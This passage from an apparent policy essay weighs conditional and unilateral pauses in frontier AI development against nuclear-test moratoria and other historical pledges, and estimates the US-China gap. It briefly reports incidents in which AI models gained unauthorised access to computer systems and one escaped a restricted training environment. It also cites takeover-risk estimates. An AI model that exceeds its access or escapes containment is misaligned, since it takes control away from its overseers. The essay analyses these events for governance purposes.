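- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

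Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

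Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The terms still improve on those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), under which the company had to approve outside testers' publications.

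These evaluators could help American companies trust one another during a joint pause. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could report, without revealing technical secrets, that the company had no large training run under way. But Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

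A foreign government would have stronger objections. Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit whose evidence an American company had edited, and the evaluators would know nothing about a secret government project elsewhere. These arrangements also give Washington no access to Chinese developers, and even an honest evaluator inside DeepSeek might not know what a military laboratory was doing.

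### How much a cheat could gain

No inspection system will catch every violation immediately. A rough estimate of what a cheat could gain before the other side found out is

gain from cheating ≈ pace of progress × detection delay × relative effectiveness.

The pace is how fast an open effort would advance without a pause. Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation until the other side discovers it. Relative effectiveness is a hidden project's speed as a share of the open effort's speed.

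Suppose an open effort makes one month of progress each month, measured at the late-2026 rate. A hidden project that is 20% as effective and goes undiscovered for six months would gain 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months of progress. The smaller this gain, the less each side needs to trust the other before pausing.

Automated AI research could increase all three factors. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to METR's analysis, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If the pace doubled again, each month of delay would allow twice as much progress. Being unable to recruit hundreds of researchers would also slow a hidden project less, because AI could do much of their work. The project might take longer to discover because fewer people would know about it.

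More efficient algorithms make the project easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run that needs Parshall's 32 MW site today would need about 11 MW in a year and 4 MW in two, well below what satellites can reliably find. Even if restrictions on research slowed efficiency gains to 50% a year, as Parshall assumes, the site would need less than 10 MW after three years.

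The numbers below are only illustrative, but they show how these changes add up.

| Hidden project | Pace | Detection delay | Relative effectiveness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly human researchers | 1 | 6 months | 20% | 1.2 months |
| AI does most of the research | 2 | 6 months | 40% | 4.8 months |
| Better algorithms also let it use a smaller site | 2 | 12 months | 40% | 9.6 months |

The last gain would erase an eight-month lead. The formula assumes steady progress, so it understates the gain if progress compounds. It also leaves out any time the other side needs to restart training.

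Parshall aims to find hidden projects within two years, because a training run that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. The longest run worth starting is 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I) years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Parshall assumes these would be 6%, 50% and 3% under a strict treaty, which gives 1/(ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03), or about two years. Parshall's figures for today are 1.37-fold yearly growth in computing power per dollar and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, so a cheat would need to finish in under nine months even if spending stayed flat.

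A two-year target could therefore be too slow for a pause that stopped large training runs but let research on algorithms continue. In the case shown in the last row of the table, inspectors would have to find the project in about six weeks, instead of a year, to bring the gain back down to 1.2 months.

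## Who moves first

Two rivals that have each promised to stop if the other does may both wait forever, and inspectors can check a pause only once it has begun. The rivals could both stop on an agreed day. Or one side could take a small step and invite the other to respond, or stop completely and wait for the other to follow.

The table compares these sequences using the earlier example's payoffs of 10 for a mutual pause, 7 for racing while the rival pauses, 3 for a mutual race, and 0 for pausing alone.

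| Sequence | What the sides must settle beforehand | Loss if the rival keeps racing | How sure the mover must be of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop on an agreed day | A date, terms and usually inspections | 3 | 50% |
| One side takes a step a tenth as large and invites a reply | Nothing | 0.3 | Between 4% and 30% |
| One side stops fully and waits | Nothing | 3 | 30% |

Going first takes less confidence in the rival than stopping on an agreed day, because the rival can watch before it decides. The mover gains 7 over the mutual race if the rival follows and loses 3 if it doesn't, so a 30% chance that the rival follows is enough. But the mover has then made its full concession up front, which gives a rival that means to cheat the largest possible opening.

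A smaller step reduces the gain and the loss in proportion, so that step alone still requires a 30% chance that the rival will match it. If a matching step would lead all the way to a mutual pause, the mover risks 0.3 to gain 7, and the required chance falls to about 4%. The true figure is somewhere in between, because a rival that intends to cheat can also match a few small steps without losing much.

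### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the small-step approach for the nuclear arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. It comes down to ten rules:

1. Announce a general intention to reduce tension before doing anything else.
2. Announce each step publicly in advance, and explain that it belongs to this plan.
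3. Invite the other side to reply, but let it choose how.
4. Take the step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing.
5. Keep taking steps for a while if no reply comes.
6. Choose steps that are unambiguous and that the other side can check.
7. Accept some risk, but never give up the ability to retaliate.
8. If the other side takes advantage, respond just enough to restore the previous position.
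9. Vary the kind of step, so that no single area becomes a weakness.
10. When the other side does reply, make the next step a little larger.

Tit-for-tat is simpler. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This works well from a fresh start, but two tit-for-tat players already in conflict will stay there because each copies the other. Osgood designed GRIT for rivals in that position, so its fifth rule is to keep making conciliatory moves for a time even if the rival doesn't respond. A company with a conditional pause pledge follows something like tit-for-tat without the cooperative first move.

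Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist who spent years testing GRIT, reviewed the evidence in 1978 and found support for most of its parts. In a typical experiment, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a preprogrammed opponent. They cooperated more when the opponent announced cooperative moves and then made them. Lindskold and Collins (1978) found that both individuals and small groups cooperated more with a GRIT opponent than with a tit-for-tat one.

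Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) later ran an experiment relevant to rivals who can't see clearly what the other is doing. Players exchanged coins that were worth twice as much to the receiver, but the receiver sometimes got fewer coins than the giver had intended. These shortfalls reduced cooperation when the partner returned exactly what it had received. Returning one coin more largely prevented this. The same generosity would stop the slide described earlier, in which two companies each underestimate the other's safeguards and keep lowering their own to match.

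These players had little at stake and many rounds to recover from a mistake, and the programmed opponents weren't designed to betray them. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might need to betray its rival only once. The experiments are decent evidence that announced small steps build trust, but poor evidence that this trust would last when one side could gain a lot by breaking it.

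### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI was the first to announce a pause, on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The company did not ask competitors to pause too. Constantin (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

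On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for "several weeks". Most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement. The pause was therefore almost certainly under way on 19 August, but anyone following the news then would have thought Anthropic was carrying on as usual, so a rival that relied on the news could not have responded to the pause.

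Anthropic did not estimate the cost of the pause. In the same post, it disclosed two earlier sacrifices: it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, starting in April, and had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It described all this as pacing within one company. For the industry as a whole, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, but it did not invite other companies to match a particular step.

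The two pauses overlapped, but each company paused after its own accidents, so neither pause was clearly a response to the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

Altman raised a coordinated pause with his staff in September, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Then, in another accident on 20 September, an internal OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment, and the company stopped training its most powerful models (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Google and the Chinese developers do not appear to have announced a matching pause on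 either occasion.

### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait before using new models in research. These measures were closer to what Osgood had in mind. No incident had forced them, and they followed a public statement in September that the industry should slow down.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including several of the most senior capabilities staff. The delay also helped Anthropic find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading that month, were up about 8% early that day.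 Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently were not alarmed.

The 14-day wait sets a company back much less. If it finishes a frontier model every 120 days, its researchers can't use the newest model about 12% of the time, though they can still use the previous one. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to 50% to 75%.

Gangwar reports that Anthropic wanted other companies to follow. Amodei was counting mainly on legislation and on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a certain practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says this almost always makes those companies more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence,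 which encourages others to do the same.

OpenAI published its own essay the same day, so it was probably not a reply. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and on safeguards for passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify a first limit, who would check it or any penalty. OpenAI did not adopt a waiting period or announce a matching delay.

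Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models a day earlier. As of early December, neither it nor any Chinese developer appears to have matched either of Anthropic's steps. About a week is too short to call the invitation a failure, and under Osgood's fifth rule Anthropic would persist for a while even if no one reciprocated.

The steps were weakest on the sixth rule because outsiders can't see when pretraining starts or which model helps with research, so competitors would have to rely on Anthropic's word or on evaluators such as METR. The third rule is also awkward for American companies, whose lawyers may worry about an open invitation to slow down. The US Federal Trade Commission has treated public invitations to stop competing on price as unlawful even when nobody accepted. Amodei's essay still called for chip controls, which made it a poor opening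 for reducing tension with China.

### Whether the United States could slow down alone

*America First*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, argues that the United States may not need China to reciprocate. If Chinese developers make progress largely by learning from American models, they can keep up with American developers but would struggle to take the lead when those developers slow down. Coordination among US companies would then slow frontier AI development everywhere, much sooner than a treaty could.

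The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have less to copy. The group adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from state-backed thieves, so if they race to build a superhuman model, China may steal it almost immediately. Slowing capabilities while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters. If Chinese dominance looked imminent, American developers could speed up again.

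The evidence for this dependence is thin. *America First* admits that it rests mostly on "a few interesting tweets", and that Chinese laboratories have invented techniques that American ones now use. Its writer would like someone to measure how much of each foreign model derives from public American ones. Even a high figure would only show how much Chinese developers rely on American models now, and they would have good reason to do more original research once there was less to copy.

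The post also suggests that US companies could slow their releases more than their internal development. This would preserve their lead but do little to slow recursive self-improvement, and Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a way to withhold information from them.

A lead is most valuable late on, when more capable models can help with safety research, and a country that uses up its lead by pausing early may have none left by then. AI Futures Project accepts that risk but thinks better security might offset it. The paused country would also have to notice its rival's progress in time to speed up again. If China secretly doubled its pace during the pause, it would close an eight-month gap in four months.

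### Two plans that begin at home

AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation. Its newer plan reverses the order, with four options that Washington could mostly take in turn:

1. A temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those used only internally.
2. The minimum shares of compute for customers and published safety research described earlier.
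3. As an alternative to the second option, the rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
4. A limit on risk itself, which outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate for each company.

The group prefers the last option, which is also the hardest to run. In its example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. The limit works out at a risk of roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies each running that risk for 18 months would together face about a 42% chance of disaster. The group acknowledges that this is enormous compared with the risk allowed in aviation, where US regulators accept a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Companies would also press the assessors for low estimates.

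If China adopted similar rules, the two systems could grow into an agreement. Domestic rules would gain about a year at most, while an international pause would gain years or decades. But a joint regime would need auditors that both governments accepted and stronger checks on hidden compute. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. The group therefore wants trials now, starting with a requirement that companies devote 5–20% of their compute to safety research. Its members disagree about whether to slow sharply today, but all would do so once AI could fully automate coding. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

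A proposal on an online forum expects governments to act only in a crisis. It imagines a president who suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence, followed by a scramble of two to four weeks to get a first deal. Three phases follow:

1. An interim deal buys about three months. American companies sign a voluntary charter and check one another, China joins before the United States has given up much of its lead, and both countries rely on spies, satellites and inspections of the few data centres large enough to matter.
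2. Governments use that time to build better verification and negotiate a lasting agreement with more countries.
3. They develop superintelligence safely, if people want it and researchers have learned how.

The proposal defends an imperfect first deal by arguing that far more money and experts would become available once leaders took the danger seriously. It estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying AI agreements. It recommends that they concentrate on tools a government would trust within weeks and leave sophisticated hardware until the interim deal is in place.

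This plan's weakness is that it depends on a warning serious enough to make two governments act and early enough to give them time. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed executives but did not change Trump's mind. Trials of domestic rules would be useful either way, because a president who had to act quickly could extend a system that already worked.

### When a first step is cheap enough

A company doesn't need a guarantee that rivals will follow if its first step is worth taking even when none do. In the earlier example, a company loses 0.3 by taking a small step that its rival ignores. If it gains at least 0.3 from the safety work it does in the meantime, it is no worse off overall. If it gains less, it accepts a net loss for a chance that the rival will follow, which is sensible if rivals can see the step and can bear the loss from copying it.

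The step also has to be small compared with the mover's lead, and easy to reverse before a rival that takes advantage can get ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait easily meets both conditions. The six-week delay meets them for a company several months ahead, but two in a row would use up three months, which may be the whole lead. A complete American halt fails unless Washington could detect a Chinese surge much faster than it can now. A trial that reserved 5% of compute for safety research would be a far safer way for the government to begin, because it could cancel the rule within days and companies would still have the other 95%.

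## What happened to earlier pledges of this kind

Governments made conditional promises to stop long before AI companies did, most often about nuclear weapons. Promises to stop nuclear tests are the closest precedent, because a country that stops testing finds it much harder to develop better weapons but keeps the ones it has.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It might resume if they kept testing. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, notes that the Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests and that the United States was about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower was angry about the timing. He went ahead with the American series and had extra tests added in case he later decided to stop. In August he agreed to halt testing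 from 31 October.

The agreed date meant neither side had to stop first, but it also gave both sides ten weeks to fit in more tests. The Soviet Union carried out 17 in September and October, then two more in November, after the halt was due to begin. Eisenhower chose to overlook those two. An AI pause with a start date announced well in advance could set off a similar rush of training runs.

The halt was soon harder to verify than American scientists had expected. They had thought they could detect underground explosions of about 5 kilotons, but data from the last American tests raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. The United States therefore wanted more inspections inside the Soviet Union, while the Soviet Union insisted on a limit of three a year.

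There was little sign of cheating. In April 1961 US intelligence thought secret Soviet tests unlikely, because getting caught would have done Moscow too much political damage. But the fear that the Soviets might cheat later strengthened the American case for resuming tests. By June, after a hostile summit in Vienna, President John F. Kennedy was discussing how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem to be at fault.

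By then neither side was under a firm obligation. Since the end of 1959 the United States had held that it was free to test but would continue to abstain. France, which had made no pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later cited French tests as a reason for resuming its own. It announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again, and did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks, but it had prepared its tests so hastily that they were of little scientific use.

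The moratorium had lasted nearly three years without a treaty or inspectors. McDonnell argues that cooperation of this kind lasts when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage, both think in terms of years or decades, and cheating is hard to hide. By the summer of 1961, none of these conditions still held.

### Kennedy's narrower promise

Kennedy tried again on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He promised only that the United States would not carry out nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes him as saying, "We will not be the first to resume". Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so he was offering to prolong an existing halt.

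A halt to atmospheric tests was much easier to check than the halt of 1958. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive fallout that is detectable abroad, so neither side needed inspectors on the other's territory. Both could also keep improving their weapons by testing underground. On 25 July, just over six weeks after the speech, negotiators initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

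The speech helped, but it was not the only cause. The United States had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed it as "deceptive to the world". Since then, the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war, and public alarm about fallout had grown.

France and China did not sign the treaty, and both later tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Under the wording of Kennedy's promise, those tests would have freed the United States to resume its own. But by then the treaty had replaced the promise, and both superpowers kept to the treaty.

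### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985–87

On 6 August 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, again halted all Soviet nuclear tests. He promised to keep the halt until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, but the Soviet halt lasted 19 months. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) reports more than 20 American tests during that period.

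In March 1986 Gorbachev said the Soviet halt to nuclear testing would last "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban--as Long as U.S. Refrains*. The United States tested that spring, but Gorbachev extended the halt again in May. In December Soviet officials drafted a plan to announce that testing would resume after the first American test of 1987 (*Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986, Wilson Center Digital Archive). That test came in February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the same month.

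President Ronald Reagan's officials objected that they couldn't verify the halt, and they remembered how abruptly the last one had ended. Reagan said the Soviets had finished their own tests, so a mutual halt would prevent the Americans from catching up. The United States was halfway through modernising its nuclear forces and wanted more tests for its planned missile defences. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before announcing the offer publicly, which made it look like propaganda.

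Verification was probably not the decisive US objection to joining the Soviet halt in nuclear testing. In December 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* that Moscow had offered inspections if the United States joined the halt, but the White House refused to link the two. Reagan concluded that month that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, an objection that no Soviet inspection offer could have met.

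The halt may still have done some good later. The United States had responded by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test. In 1988 the two sides visited each other's test sites and measured explosions together, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties limiting the size of underground tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive talks on testing. Gorbachev made other large concessions in the same years, so it is hard to say how much this one achieved.

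### The matched withdrawals of 1991

President George H. W. Bush got a much faster response with an unconditional pledge. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove those on surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later Gorbachev announced comparable measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The exchange resembled GRIT, though the first steps were far larger than Osgood had in mind.

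Both governments had reasons to make these cuts anyway. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and he was under pressure to reduce the budget deficit. One Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles during an economic crisis. Both countries had also largely completed their latest round of weapons modernisation.

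Bush took more care over the announcement than Gorbachev had in 1985. An American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. Some Soviet officials still doubted that the offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's advisers had to persuade them to respond.

Neither side gained a right to inspect the other's withdrawals. No treaty has ever limited these short-range weapons, so either country could legally bring them back.

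### The American law of 1992

Gorbachev's new halt to nuclear testing led members of Congress to propose an American one. Von Hippel writes in *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing* (2019) that Bush signed the resulting law "very reluctantly" in October 1992. By then the Soviet Union and then Russia had gone two years without a test, and France had stopped testing that April.

The law banned American tests until July 1993, then allowed some under strict conditions until 30 September 1996. After that it banned them "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test". According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, an earlier version, which the Senate passed in August, would have let American testing resume only if the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, conducted a test.

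The first challenge came before that clause took effect. In July 1993 President Bill Clinton extended the halt until September 1994. He said that if another country tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve them. China tested on 5 October. Clinton ordered the preparations but never held a test, and in March 1994 he extended the halt for another year.

He had good reasons to hold back from testing. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, so one more Chinese test did little to reduce the American lead. An American test would also have damaged the negotiations for a worldwide ban, which produced a treaty in 1996.

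As worded in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the law lifts the US ban on testing if a foreign state tests even once after the 1996 date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, so the United States has been legally free to resume since then. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but in August 2026 Bidgood and Revill wrote that the US halt still held. Like the naval escalator clause, the law permitted a response without requiring one, so a small nuclear power could not force the United States to resume testing.

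### Putin's offer on New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, which had already stopped.

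Trump told a reporter that the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better one that would include China. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China therefore has less reason to accept limits. By asking for a broader agreement, Washington could leave the narrower offer unanswered without rejecting it.

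Six days after the treaty expired, Russia made a looser version of the promise. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits as long as it saw the United States doing so (Isachenkov, 2026, *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but a senior State Department official said he knew of no agreement to keep the limits.

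In March, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study wrote that both countries still seemed to be observing the limits informally. In July, a Russian envoy complained that the United States was ready to deploy more warheads, but acknowledged that Washington had not announced an increase (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026)). By August there was no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that when the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November, they promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

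It is too early to credit Putin's offer with this restraint. Each government may have held back because the other did, or because it was not yet ready to deploy more. Governments can count missile silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, so without inspections either side could have exceeded the warhead limit unnoticed.

### Europe's offer on emissions

The European Union used a conditional pledge to try to get other countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2007 its leaders promised to reduce EU emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They also promised to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

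Other countries announced their targets around the time of the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009. The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17% below their 2005 level, or only about 4% below their 1990 level. China offered to reduce emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45%, which would still let its total emissions grow. The EU decided that these offers did not meet its condition and kept its target at a 20% cut.

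The EU had not defined "comparable" in advance, and it was hard to judge when each country used a different measure. Countries negotiating an AI pause could have the same trouble if one offered to limit training compute and another offered to limit capabilities. The EU's offer was also too small to persuade the United States or China to change its energy policy, since the extra ten percentage points came to only about 1% of world emissions.

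In 2010 the British, French and German environment ministers argued for moving to 30% anyway, partly because the recession had made the cuts cheaper. The EU did not adopt the higher target, but its emissions were more than 30% below the 1990 level by 2020, helped by the pandemic.

### The cases compared

In the table, the harm from being cheated is low if a side that kept its pledge would have lost little when the other secretly broke its own. These ratings are rough, and the two sides sometimes disagreed about them at the time.

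| Pledge | Clear condition? | Easy to observe? | Low cost of being cheated? | Reply within a year? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Yes: the United States and Britain stop too | Partly: small underground tests were hard to detect | Yes at first; Washington later doubted it | Yes, in under five months | Held for nearly three years, then collapsed |
| Kennedy on atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes: no other state tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes, in just over six weeks | Treaty |
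| Gorbachev's test halt, 1985 | Yes: the United States stops too | Partly | Disputed: Washington feared falling behind | No, only a counter-offer | Ended after 19 months; helped later talks |
| Bush's withdrawals, 1991 | None: he would act anyway | Partly: warheads are easy to hide | Yes | Yes, in eight days | Large cuts on both sides, but no treaty |
| US testing law, 1992 | Yes: no foreign state tests after September 1996 | Mostly | Yes: the United States was far ahead | Mixed: Russia and France had already stopped; China tested | No American test since, despite foreign ones |
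| Putin on New START, 2025 | Yes: the United States keeps the same limits | Partly: satellites can't count warheads | Probably, for one year | No formal reply | Treaty expired; no announced increase by July 2026 |
| EU emissions offer, 2007 | No: "comparable" efforts | Yes, from national reports | Partly: industry would bear extra costs | No | The EU kept its 20% target |

A clear condition was not enough to get a reply. Gorbachev and Putin set some of the clearest conditions, but the United States did not want what they were offering. The quickest replies came from the Soviet Union in 1963 and 1991, when it had to give up little that it still wanted. In 1963 it could keep testing nuclear weapons underground, and in 1991 cutting its arsenal saved money it badly needed.

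Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral restraint is more likely to succeed once weapons development has levelled off. That fits the difference between 1985, when the United States was in the middle of a build-up, and 1991, when both countries had nearly finished theirs. This is a bad sign for an AI pledge, because AI capabilities were growing faster in 2026 than in 2025.

The two longest-lasting halts to nuclear testing continued even after other countries tested weapons. The 1963 treaty did not depend on France or China, and the 1992 law did not require the United States to resume testing if another country tested. The 1958 halt had neither protection, and it ended as soon as one superpower decided to leave.

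Seven cases are too few to establish any of this. Six concern nuclear weapons and involve the United States and Moscow, and they influenced one another. The collapse of 1961 made Reagan's officials wary in 1985, and Gorbachev's reply to Bush in 1991 led to the American law a year later. The cases are also famous, and a private offer that a rival government ignored may have left little trace. The Soviet Union may have replied quickly in 1991 more because it was falling apart than because of how Bush made the offer.

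### Where AI differs

The superpowers could not agree on how to detect nuclear tests of less than 20 kilotons, and they would find it harder to agree on how to detect an improved AI training method. A nuclear test is a single explosion that shakes the ground, usually at a known site. AI development goes on all the time in buildings that look like other data centres, and much of the progress comes from researchers trying out ideas on a small scale.

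AI development is also a business. Governments ran the nuclear test programmes and could stop them by order, without losing customers or investors. A government that promised an AI pause would have to make private companies give up revenue, and those companies could lobby against it or move work abroad. The European climate offer is closer to an AI pause in this respect, because governments would have had to impose the extra cuts on industry.

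Countries that stopped nuclear testing kept their existing weapons, which still deterred an attack. A rival that cheated might improve its designs, but it was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage within a few months. A hidden AI project, by contrast, could erase the other side's whole lead before anyone discovered the project.

Kennedy's promise suggests starting with the part of AI development that is easiest to see, such as training runs that need a very large data centre. Rivals could check for these without full access to each other's laboratories. But the United States and the Soviet Union conducted hundreds more underground tests after 1963, and AI developers could likewise keep improving their models in every way their pledge didn't cover.

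## How a mutual pause would shift the balance between the United States and China

A pause on large training runs in both countries would still let their chipmakers, researchers, spies and armed forces continue their work. Before agreeing, each government would probably ask whether the pause would help its rival more. That depends on how far apart the two countries are in AI when they stop, and on which makes better use of the work the pause still allows.

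### The gap in 2026

By most measures, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to eight months in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. It examined DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (CAISI, 2026) and published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Also in July, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which the blogger scaling01 placed on two indexes that each combine many tests (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a result on a newer index for K3's October successor.

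| Chinese model | Measurement | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks | About 4 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | EconoTimes, Progress Index | About 3, behind one American model |

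Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by 7 months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. At Davos in January, Hassabis put Chinese companies about 6 months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro seemed to have nearly closed the gap. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked it fourth in the world with 55 points. In December, EconoTimes put it 11 or 12 points behind the leading closed models, with a score of 46 or 47. A finished model's score shouldn't fall eight or nine points in six weeks, so Artificial Analysis had probably revised its index, and the October ranking may not be comparable with the December gap.

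The American lead in hardware is far larger. Chung estimates in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it is more likely to run short of chips than of power.

Talent is harder to compare. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and that China produced 41% of the top papers. These figures don't count researchers, but they don't suggest that China lacks good ones.

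### Why estimates in months differ

Most published figures for the gap measure how many months ago the leader had what the follower has now. A forward-looking gap instead estimates how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, and it would matter more if the Americans stopped, because China could then draw level in that time. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index by the backward-looking measure, but projected that Moonshot and its rival Z.ai would each need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Based on the trend for Chinese developers as a whole, the projection was 11 months.

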